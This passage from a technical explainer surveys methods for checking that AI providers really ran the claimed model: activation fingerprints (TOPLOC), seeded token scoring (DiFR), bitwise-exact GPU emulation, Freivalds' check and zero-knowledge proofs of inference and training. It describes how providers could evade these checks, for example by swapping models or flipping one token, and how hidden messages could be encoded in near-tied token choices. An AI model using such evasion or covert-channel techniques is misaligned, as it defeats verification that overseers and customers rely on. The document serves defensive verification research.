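Storing the position and value of each activation would take 768 bytes for every 32 tokens. The provider can reduce this to 258 bytes by storing the coefficients of a polynomial that gives each activation's value at its position. A straight line can pass through any two points with different positions, a parabola through any three, and a polynomial with 128 coefficients through 128. The hospital uses the coefficients to recalculate the values.

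Ong and colleagues varied the type and number of GPUs and the attention kernel. At most 28 exponents differed in honest runs. At least 67 differed when they added a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, and at least 125 differed when they used the wrong model. The method therefore raised no false alarms and missed none of these changes. But they chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in their honest runs, so the lack of false alarms does not show how the method would perform on new models or GPUs.

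TOPLOC is less reliable at detecting smaller changes. It distinguished 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic by only a narrow margin, and Ong and colleagues did not test whether it detects KV cache compression. They expect slight changes to the prompt or a little extra fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. They also warn that a customer might search for prompts with unusually large rounding errors to make an honest provider fail the check.

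The method also does not check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could have a smaller model write the answer, then run the correct model once over the finished text and record those activations. It could also write "no sign of pneumonia" by hand and pass the test. A matching record shows only that someone ran the right model on the text, which does not establish result equivalence.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained partly on answers that untrusted machines generated. Its developers used TOPLOC to check those machines and checked sampling separately. They say a verifier can check the records up to 100 times faster than the machines generate the answers. The verifier can save more time by checking only a random selection, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work.

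### DiFR: using the sampling seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also checks the choice of tokens. With its main method, Token-DiFR, the provider needs to save only the text, as long as the verifier knows the sampling seed and settings.

As in SGLang's deterministic mode, the program adds a seeded random number, scaled by the temperature, to each candidate's logit and picks the highest total. The verifier calculates the same totals and gives each token in the provider's answer a score:

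d = highest total − total of the token that the provider sent

Suppose the verifier gets totals of 14.20 for "no" and 14.18 for "a" after "The scan shows". If the provider sent "no", d is 0. If it sent "a", d is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the total for "a" had been 9.10, d would be 5.10, which would be much harder to explain.

The verifier limits the effect of extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. It sets the threshold by scoring runs known to be honest, which may include runs on different types of GPU.

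Karvonen and colleagues tested three models. In honest runs with vLLM, 97% to almost 100% of the tokens matched the verifier's. However, 92% to 93% also matched when the provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits, and 76% to 85% matched when it had used the wrong seed. Many tokens are so predictable that a worse model picks the same ones. The verifier therefore needs a lot of text to detect a change.

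The table shows how well the average score separated dishonest runs from honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. It covers only thresholds that give false alarms in less than 1% of honest cases. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
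| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The abstract reports a value above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but that measure also counts thresholds with higher false-alarm rates.

The test missed the change in temperature because the honest runs came from different types of GPU, which made their scores vary more. When the provider and the verifier used the same GPU and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Averaging also missed a simulated bug that replaced 1% of the tokens with a random choice between the two most likely ones. A version of the test that kept only the most extreme scores detected this bug with 10,000 tokens.

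Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B in another popular program, Hugging Face Transformers, with the same settings produced larger differences than compressing the KV cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of the main comparison because including them would have meant tolerating differences as large as those from compression. They say the user should decide whether to accept such a difference.

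The paper's other method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, as TOPLOC does. The provider and the verifier use a shared random matrix to reduce each token's activations to a few numbers, then measure how far apart the two sets are. The method detected 4-bit weights within about four tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It does not need the sampling seed, but like TOPLOC it cannot show that the model generated the text.

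In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to check five public services running Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, which removed the need for a seed. The scores for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with what those companies advertised, while the other three services differed more from the reference. Two of these added an older standard text to each prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a service differs from the reference, but not that its answers are worse. A dishonest provider could also pass this test by behaving honestly only at temperature zero.

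### One changed token

A tolerance test on thousands of tokens gives little information about a single answer. Many services exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. In honest runs of Qwen3-8B, the verifier's calculation excluded about one in 2,000 of the tokens generated, presumably because they were close to the cut-off. If such tokens occur independently, an honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 22% chance of containing at least one.

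The hospital therefore can't reject a report because of one unexpected token. A provider could change "no" to "a" in one report and still pass the test, even though the change would reverse the report's meaning and violate result equivalence.

Cankaya is also concerned about hidden messages. When two tokens are nearly tied, a provider could encode a secret in its choice between them, and a tolerance test would treat each choice as rounding noise. Statistical tests can limit this leak but cannot reduce it to zero. An exact comparison would not leave the provider free to choose between nearly tied tokens.

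### Identical bits from ordinary software

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers on rented NVIDIA GPUs. He did not turn on any deterministic settings. He repeated runs of several families of models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, and compared internal values or the probabilities of possible tokens. The results were identical to the last bit as long as he kept the following the same:

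- the GPU model
- the software versions
- the format of the compressed weights and the kernel that reads them
- the number of GPUs that share each layer
- the batch size

The exceptions involved some kernels that unpack weights stored as whole numbers. Qwen3-8B in the compressed GPTQ format gave identical results with one of vLLM's kernels, but not with another that used atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results varied for a similar reason.

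Switching between copies of the same GPU did not change the results. Cankaya ran one prompt ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products, and each product gave the same result all ten times. The two versions of the A100 agreed with each other, and so did two versions of the H100 and the H200. Results differed between all other pairs of products.

Software updates sometimes changed the results. Updating CUDA from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change the results on an A100, but versions 11.8 and 12.1 produced activations that differed by 1% to 5%.

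Changing the batch size usually changed the results too, but not always. During text generation, batches of four and five requests sometimes gave bitwise identical results. When the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size did not affect the results.

From these experiments, Cankaya concludes that a provider should record five things:

1. The GPU model.
2. The exact weights, in the precision in which the server stores them.
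3. How the provider divides the model among GPUs, both for reading prompts and for generating text.
4. The software versions and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes between steps, and recording it takes one integer per step. If a server reads some prompts while generating text for other requests in the same step, the provider also has to record which requests were at each stage and how long their texts were. The list covers only the arithmetic, so the verifier also needs the sampling seed and settings.

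The provider can save a cryptographic hash of the last layer's activations for the final token of a long text, rather than store all the activations. The last layer's activations for that token depend on almost everything the model calculated earlier, so a difference in an earlier step will usually change the hash. The verifier repeats the computation and compares hashes.

Records need to state precision carefully. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that modern NVIDIA GPUs often carry out "FP32" matrix multiplications in TF32, which first rounds the inputs to fewer digits. A verifier who used true FP32 would then get different bits than an honest provider whose GPU used TF32.

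### Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor

A verifier with the same GPU and software can run the job again. For a verifier without that GPU, Cankaya wrote an emulator that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It has to imitate the GPU in three respects.

The first is how **tensor cores**, the GPU's matrix circuits, add numbers. On an A100, a tensor core adds eight products to a running total in one operation. It lines up all nine numbers with the largest, cuts off any digits outside a 26-bit window, and adds what is left. For example, suppose we add 1,000, 0.6 and 0.6 with room for only four decimal digits. Ordinary arithmetic rounds after each addition, giving 1,001 and then 1,002. The tensor core's method cuts both 0.6s down to 0 and gives 1,000. NVIDIA does not officially document this behaviour.

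The emulator must also reproduce special functions such as exponentials and square roots. The GPU approximates these with built-in tables, and its results can differ from correctly rounded ones by up to two units in the last binary place. Cankaya ran the exponential function on every possible 32-bit input and saved the results in a 4 GB table.

Finally, the emulator has to follow each kernel's **reduction order**. NVIDIA publishes the code for its CUTLASS library, but PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source. Cankaya catalogued which kernel cuBLAS chooses for each matrix shape and matched each of these kernels to one of four reduction orders. The emulator also has to copy details such as when the GPU shortens a number to 16 bits and when the compiler merges a multiplication with an addition, which removes a rounding step.

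He tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. With CUTLASS, the emulator matched every intermediate value he compared in the feed-forward block on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the attention block, it matched all of the roughly 71 million values for a text of 4,000 tokens on an A100. It also matched a complete pass through the model on an A100.

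The emulator also matched cuBLAS in most tests. The exception was the H100 with a 100-token text, where 37.9% of the values in one matrix multiplication differed because cuBLAS had chosen a kernel from a closed family called nvjet. There were no differences at 250 tokens or more. Confidential mode can affect which kernels some software chooses, but turning it on did not change the H100's results in this test.

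Cankaya considers the nvjet problem an edge case because it disappears for longer texts, but it may matter more when a model generates text. The matrices then have one row per request, so a batch of 100 requests has the same shape as a single 100-token prompt. The published emulator tests appear to cover only texts processed in one pass.

*Hawkeye*, the system for imitating a trainer's GPU, separately supports part of this approach. Its developers designed inputs that reveal how tensor cores round and in what order they add. Their exact matches covered three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and both 16-bit and 8-bit formats.

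The emulator is also limited to NVIDIA GPUs, though other researchers have studied AMD's matrix circuits in a similar way. It covers only dense models, in which every token uses all the weights, while most leading models, including DeepSeek's, use a mixture of experts. Cankaya got identical results when he ran mixture-of-experts models repeatedly on GPUs. He also inspected the code of one such model and found no type of arithmetic that the emulator lacked, but he has not yet emulated one.

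The work does not cover the backward pass, the part of training that calculates gradients, so an exact match in these tests is evidence about result equivalence, not about bitwise equivalence of trained weights.

### How many answers to check

The verifier can sample the provider's records at random, as ReplayAudit's auditor samples training steps. If a share p of the records is false, each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − p. The chance that k checks find at least one false record is therefore

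P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200. The chance that every check misses the false records is 0.999^3200, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of detecting the fraud. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is far more than 3,200. With 32,000 checks, the verifier would have the same chance of detecting fraud in only 0.01% of the records.

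Cankaya estimates the computation needed to check a large model that uses 100 billion weights per token, on texts of 6,000 tokens. The arithmetic for 3,200 checks would occupy about three server processors for a day. He expects the emulator to need at least ten times as much computation, so about 30 processors. By his figures, ten times as many checks on much longer texts would need thousands of processors.

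A provider must cheat on many answers to save much money, so here too, sampling is more likely to catch it than to catch someone who changes one particular answer. If one record in a million is false, 3,200 random checks have only about a 0.3% chance of finding it.

Result equivalence forbids that one false answer too. To be sure of finding it, the hospital would have to recompute every answer. If that cost too much, it could recompute all the answers that affect urgent decisions and a sample of the rest.

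### Choosing between the two kinds of check

Exact comparison can reveal more than a tolerance test. Cankaya examined what a verifier could detect by repeating a computation on a different type of GPU and allowing for the resulting noise. He divided the difference caused by a false record by the difference caused by the change of GPU alone. A ratio near 1 means the verifier could not tell a false record from a change of GPU.

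| What the record got wrong | Ratio when reading a prompt | Ratio when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Format of 4-bit weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | Not tested |

A tolerance test would therefore catch a false claim about the weights' format but not about the batch size. An exact comparison would usually catch a false batch size, because recomputing with the wrong size tends to produce different bits. This matters if the verifier wants to know whether the provider secretly added its own work to a batch. An exact comparison would still miss some cases, because some batch sizes give identical results, and with batch-invariant kernels the batch size does not affect the output.

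Exact comparison also removes the need to choose a threshold, which caused difficulty in both proof-of-learning and DiFR. But the verifier has to know far more about the provider's system. A company with custom kernels would have to disclose them, and a new version of CUDA, PyTorch or the attention software might require changes to the emulator. If the verifier got one detail wrong, an honest provider would fail the check.

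An exact check of generated text may also be slower. A tolerance test can process the finished answer in one pass, but that can round differently from generating the answer token by token, so an exact check would probably have to repeat the original steps.

Karvonen and colleagues agree that checking for equality is simple when the hardware and software are fixed and the kernels are batch-invariant, but they expect statistical tests to remain necessary for comparing providers with different systems. A hospital choosing among several companies that run the same open model would probably find Token-DiFR more practical. If the hospital depended on one provider for important decisions and could obtain the same type of GPU, exact comparison would give it much better evidence about each answer.

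If an exact comparison failed, a tolerance test could then help show whether the mismatch seemed to come from the wrong software version or a different model.

### Who can see the records

Like an auditor of training, the verifier has to see the weights and the inputs. A hospital that owns its model and sends its own images has access to both, as does a customer of an open model. But a customer of a company that keeps its weights secret would have to rely on assurances from the company or from an auditor the customer trusts.

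Rival states would have the same problem on a larger scale. Cankaya's work is meant partly for agreements in which governments limit their AI development and want to check each other's data centres. Neither side would want to hand over its weights or its users' prompts, and each might distrust the other's chips or attestation.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to do such checks. Devices on a data centre's network cables would record hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the other state, which would later pick some hashes at random. The data centre's owner would put the original data for those hashes into a sealed computing environment on the site. This environment would repeat the work and release only an answer in an agreed form. Both states would inspect the installation, and several independently made computers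 would check one another's results.

The draft assumes that a state would cheat only if it expected to stay undetected, so even a moderate chance of discovery could deter it. Because a mismatch can have an innocent cause, treating every mismatch as a violation could destroy the agreement. The states would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. The draft proposes replacing the repeated computation with zero-knowledge proofs if those become practical.

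## Checking by algebra: Slalom and zero-knowledge proofs

Recomputing an answer takes about as much arithmetic as producing it, but for some calculations a verifier can confirm the result with far less. Matrix multiplication is one of them, and it makes up most of the work in a neural network.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses this fact to speed up a server that has a TEE, or enclave, in its processor and an ordinary, untrusted GPU. The enclave could run the whole network itself, but slowly. Instead, it sends the matrix multiplications to the GPU and checks each product before using it. The enclave does the rest of the computation, which is only about 1.5% of the total for the image network VGG16.

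### Freivalds' check

Suppose the enclave asks the GPU to multiply two matrices, A and B, and the GPU returns C. To check that AB = C, the enclave uses a method that Freivalds published in 1977. It draws a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For example, let

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

This C is correct, so the two sides agree for every r. Now suppose the GPU returns 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), the enclave gets

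A(Br) = A(11, 15) = (41, 93)

Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The second entries differ, so the enclave rejects the product. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), and the enclave does not detect the error because this r multiplies the second column of C by zero.

The calculation uses the integers modulo a prime p, a field in which only the remainder after division by p counts. Let D = C − AB. The check misses an error only if Dr = 0. In the example, D has a single non-zero entry and Dr = (0, r₂), so the check misses the error only when r₂ is 0. In general, if C is wrong, D has at least one non-zero entry. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of the entry that multiplies this non-zero entry can make that row of Dr zero. If the enclave draws each entry of r at random from a set S of field elements, the chance of missing an error is therefore at most 1/|S|, where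 |S| is the size of the set. With k independent trials, it is at most 1/|S|^k.

The check takes 3n² multiplications for n by n matrices, while computing the product the usual way takes n³. It saves nothing for the 2 by 2 example, but for 1,000 by 1,000 matrices it replaces a billion multiplications with three million.

A trained network's weights W don't change between requests, so the enclave can calculate Wr in advance. Each check then takes only one multiplication for every number that enters or leaves the layer. The enclave no longer has to hold the weights, which reduces the memory it needs for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB. This mattered in 2018 because SGX processors had only 128 MB of protected memory. The enclave can reuse r but must keep it secret. An attacker who knew that r was (1, 0) could change the second column without being detected.

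### Whole numbers and hidden inputs

Freivalds' check needs exact arithmetic, so Slalom converts the network to whole numbers by multiplying every input and weight by 256 and rounding. For example, 0.34 becomes 87 and 1.2 becomes 307. Their product is 26,709, which Slalom divides by 256 and rounds to 104. This represents about 0.406, close to the true product of 0.408. The conversion lowered the accuracy of the tested models by less than 0.5%.

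Slalom works modulo 2²⁴ − 3, which is just below the point where FP32 stops representing every whole number. Sums of whole numbers are the same in any reduction order, so the enclave can require equality. Tramèr and Boneh ran the check twice per layer and drew each entry of r from about a million values. For a network with 50 layers, the GPU's chance of getting a wrong result accepted was less than 1 in 22 billion. Apart from that chance, a customer who trusts the enclave gets result equivalence, but the reference run uses the rounded network.

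The enclave can also hide the inputs from the GPU. It adds a random mask m to the input x, and later removes the mask's effect from the result:

W(x + m) − Wm = Wx

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The input is 7 and the mask is 50, so the GPU receives 57 and returns 3 × 57 = 171, which is 70 modulo 101. The enclave has already calculated 3 × 50 = 150, which is 49 modulo 101. It subtracts 49 from 70 and gets 21, which is 3 × 7. The mask could have been any number, so 57 reveals nothing about the input. The enclave must use each mask only once. The GPU still receives the weights unmasked, so Slalom would protect the hospital's images but not the developer's model.

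With Slalom, VGG16's throughput was up to 20.3 times that of running entirely inside the enclave, or up to 10.7 times with masking. MobileNet, which does little arithmetic per layer, ran 3.6 to 6.4 times as fast without masking. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster than the enclave, so Slalom recovered only part of the lost speed. An attested GPU loses much less speed, but the customer has to trust it.

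### Why training was harder

Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. Training consists largely of the same matrix products, but the weights change after every batch, so Wr and Wm go out of date as soon as the enclave has computed them. The weights also change so much in size during training that a fixed scale of 256 would not suit them.

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) reduces verification work by checking only some of the steps. The GPU calculates the gradients. The enclave chooses the batches, clips the gradients to a narrow range and updates the weights, then repeats randomly chosen steps to check the GPU's results. Because of the clipping, one false gradient can change the model only slightly, so an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor has to tamper with many steps. If the attacker had to tamper with 10% of them, 66 random checks would detect the tampering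 with a probability of 99.9%.

GOAT was 2 to 20 times faster than training inside the enclave, but it does not achieve bitwise equivalence, because an attacker could alter a single gradient and probably go undetected. It also exposes the training data to the GPU.

A system called DarKnight hides the data with masks that need no advance calculation. As *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (2021) explains, its enclave mixes several inputs with random noise and sends each mixture to a different GPU. In a simplified version with one image x and noise m, one GPU gets x + m and another gets x + 2m. The enclave recovers the result from their answers:

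2W(x + m) − W(x + 2m) = Wx

A third GPU working on x + 3m would let the enclave check the other two. Secrecy depends on the GPUs not sharing what they receive, because two of them could subtract their mixtures to find m.

### From a computation to a proof

All these systems still need a TEE. A zero-knowledge proof does not, because its security rests on mathematics that the customer can check on any computer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review how such proofs work for neural networks. For an inference service, there are four stages:

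1. **Commitment.** The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, such as a Merkle root, so that it cannot change them later.
2. **Circuit.** The model's program becomes a long list of equations over a finite field, called a circuit. Matrix products turn into multiplications and additions. For functions such as exponentials, the circuit requires each pair of input and output to appear in a fixed table.
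3. **Proof.** The provider runs the model, records all the intermediate values, and constructs a proof that they satisfy every equation.
4. **Verification.** The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the request and the answer, without seeing the weights.

Many of the larger systems handle matrix products with the sumcheck protocol, which relies on random challenges much as Freivalds' check does. Suppose the provider claims that 3 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 10. These four numbers are the values of f(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b when a and b are each 0 or 1. The protocol then runs as follows:

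1. The provider adds up the values for b = 0 and b = 1 and sends the total as a formula in a, which is 4 + 2a. The customer checks that the formula's values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10.
2. The customer picks a random a, say 5, for which the formula gives 14. The provider sends f(5, b) = 8 − 2b. Its values at b = 0 and b = 1 are 8 and 6, which add up to 14.
3. The customer picks a random b, say 3, for which the new formula gives 2. The provider uses its commitment to prove that f(5, 3) is indeed 2.

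A provider that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random a. The provider then has to send another false formula in the next step, and the last step exposes the false claim.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The provider usually derives the challenges by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

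An auditor can check a zero-knowledge proof without seeing its secret inputs. But whoever constructs the proof needs all the data, so a cloud company proving that it trained the hospital's model correctly would see every image. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) adds that proofs of training do not normally hide the training procedure, which the developer wanted to keep secret.

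### How long the proofs take

zkLLM, published in 2024, was an early system for models with billions of weights. For a 13-billion-weight model, it took 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass, according to Karvonen and colleagues. They repeat an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. That assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas newer systems prove a whole text at once.

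Checking a proof is much quicker than producing one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a zkLLM proof for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check, and was only 183 KB in size.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a faster system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve, which appeared at about the same time. The table lists these systems and others that Xia and colleagues review. The teams used different hardware, levels of security and input lengths, so the times are only roughly comparable.

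| System | What it proves | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2,048 tokens, 13 billion weights | 803 s | 1 A100 |
| zkGPT | One inference by GPT-2 | 21.8 s | CPU server |
| DeepProve | A whole text by GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | CPU server |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 1 RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve | 1,024-token windows, Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens per second | 1 H100 |
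| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 s | 1 A100 |
| VFT | One fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 s | 2–4 GPUs |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own software, below the factor of 10,000 or more that the Verde team expected in 2025. According to Solberg, a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents.

However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. They reveal a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model. They are also large, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and take up about 18.8 MB per request. By default, each proves only the one token that follows the window, so FlashProve's speed does not mean it can prove 111 new tokens of an answer per second.

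Proofs of training are much less advanced. Proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. For the largest model, each step takes about 250 seconds to prove, so proving a 1,000-step job would take almost three days on one GPU. These figures are for LoRA, which avoids most of the difficulty of proving full training because it keeps the original weights fixed.

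In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer proves how well the finished model scores on test texts, instead of proving the training run. The trainer first commits to the weights, and an auditor then chooses the texts. For a 13-billion-weight model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, and this time does not depend on how long training lasted. But a score cannot replace bitwise equivalence, because it would not reveal backdoors like those of Goldwasser and colleagues.

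### Which computation the proof covers

These proofs work on whole numbers, while GPUs normally run language models in floating point. In their review, Xia and colleagues note that all the provers they measured first convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers. The proof then shows that a rounded copy of the model gave a certain answer, so it matters whether the provider serves its customers with that copy or the original.

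If the provider serves the rounded copy, the proof establishes result equivalence with that copy as the reference. The proof also avoids the problems with reduction order, batch size and GPU type, because these do not affect sums of whole numbers. Solberg designed Sable for this case. Its rules fix every rounding step, how each token is chosen from an agreed seed, and where the answer stops. FlashProve does not check sampling and would accept an answer that the provider had cut short.

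This exactness requires a somewhat different model. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the BF16 original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. If the disagreements were independent, the two would produce the same 20 tokens only about 5% of the time. The rounded versions of two Qwen3 models still scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A customer might well accept such a model, but would need to know that it was not the original.

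If the provider serves the BF16 model but proves the rounded copy, the proof does not establish result equivalence. An honest provider often could not produce an exact proof for the text it sent, because the rounded copy would have generated different text. FlashProve can optionally check every token of a stored answer by a looser standard, which amounts to a tolerance test.

Working modulo a prime can also make the proved computation differ from the intended one. Modulo 101, 3 × 40 = 120 becomes 19, so a dishonest provider could claim that 3 × 40 is 19 and still satisfy the equation. zkLLM uses a prime so large that no number in the model comes near it. Sable uses a smaller prime, about 2.1 billion, because arithmetic with smaller numbers is faster. It therefore has to prove that both sides of every equation stay below the prime.

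For training, the rounding is a bigger obstacle. A proof about rounded weights cannot show that the BF16 weights from a GPU match a reference run bit for bit. Applying Freivalds' check to the floating-point numbers directly doesn't work either, because it can reject a correct product. In FP32, let

A = 1, 1, B = [[16,777,216, 0], [1, 1]]

The first entry of AB is 16,777,217, which rounds to 16,777,216, so an honest GPU returns C = (16,777,216, 1). With r = (1, 1), Cr also rounds to 16,777,216. But Br = (16,777,216, 2), so A(Br) = 16,777,218, and the enclave would reject the honest GPU's result because the two values differ.

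*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Bitan and colleagues to adapt proofs like sumcheck so that they tolerate rounding. Let y be the claimed output and C(x) the exact one, computed without rounding. The customer always accepts an honest proof if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, and almost always rejects if |y − C(x)| > Δ, where Δ is the larger limit. The result is theoretical. Two GPUs that round differently could both be close enough to C(x) to pass, so passing would not establish that their outputs match bit for bit.

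### A plan for proving frontier pre-training

A proof can also express the rules of floating-point arithmetic themselves as equations, by splitting each number into its sign, exponent and digits. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed to do this for the largest training runs. They want governments to be able to check what a company claims about its training, such as the total amount of computation. Their plan works roughly as follows:

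1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of its training procedure, data and initial weights.
2. At every training step, the GPUs publish Merkle roots of six tensors in each layer. Devices on the network cables separately hash the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor picks a step, a layer and some random entries. The company repeats that part of the step on its own GPUs to recover the numbers.
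4. The company proves that these numbers match the published roots, and that each sampled result follows from its inputs under the rules of BF16 and FP32.

The auditor sees only hashes and proofs, so the company can keep its data, weights and even its training procedure secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of about 2% to 10%, which they call single-digit, for training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

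The overhead is low because the auditor checks only a sample of the computation. For most matrix products, it checks 4,605 entries, which is almost certain to reveal a change to 1% of the entries. But in a matrix of 2,048 by 16,384 numbers, it would have about a 1 in 7,300 chance of finding a single false entry. The claim that the proof covers the GPU's actual floating-point computation is therefore true only of the sampled entries in the sampled steps.

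Checking everything, as bitwise equivalence requires, would be far too expensive. By the proposal's figures, a full proof of one training step would take 1,024 GPUs more than 170 years. Sampling would reduce this to about 7 hours and $14,000 per step, but proving a run of 100,000 steps would still cost $1.4 billion, against a training budget of $100 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead suggest proving ten whole steps and about 10,600 smaller pieces, for about $326,000.

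The plan may be enough to enforce a limit on computation, because a company that secretly trained a larger model or used twice as much data would have to change far more than one entry. It is less suitable for a customer who fears a carefully placed backdoor.

Most of the plan exists only on paper, and its figures have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Deterministic training takes 1.6–8.2% longer | Measured with Llama 7B on eight H100s |
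| Hashing adds 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for a kernel that still needs optimising |
| One multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations | Estimate, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Proving a sampled step takes 7 hours | Calculation from an assumed proving speed |
| Total overhead is 2–10% | Extrapolation to a model almost 60 times larger |
| A proof of concept is possible in about 36 months | Forecast |

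The measured figure covers only one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Large runs often also split each layer across several GPUs, which requires adding up partial results within a server. The researchers tested this addition and found that the deterministic settings cut the connection's speed by 64% or 89%. They think a custom kernel could avoid the loss.

The equations may not match the hardware yet either. The proposal describes a circuit that adds products one at a time, with standard FP32 rounding. Cankaya found that an A100's tensor cores add eight products at once and cut off some digits. A proof that followed the standard rules would sometimes reject the honest result of such a chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that each type of GPU needs its own circuit, and include this among 13 open problems:

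| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut like Freivalds' check for floating point; fewer equations per multiplication; a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation |
| Determinism | Faster deterministic attention in training; circuits for different types of GPU |
| Independent evidence | An open-source device for hashing network traffic; matching that traffic to tensors; observing traffic inside a server; telling hardware faults from cheating |
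| Wider use | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; training across several data centres; converting training code into the format that the proof needs |

Backpropagation, which calculates gradients in training, is the riskiest of these. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a model with only a million weights, and they accept that they would have to redesign the protocol if they hit a fundamental obstacle there.
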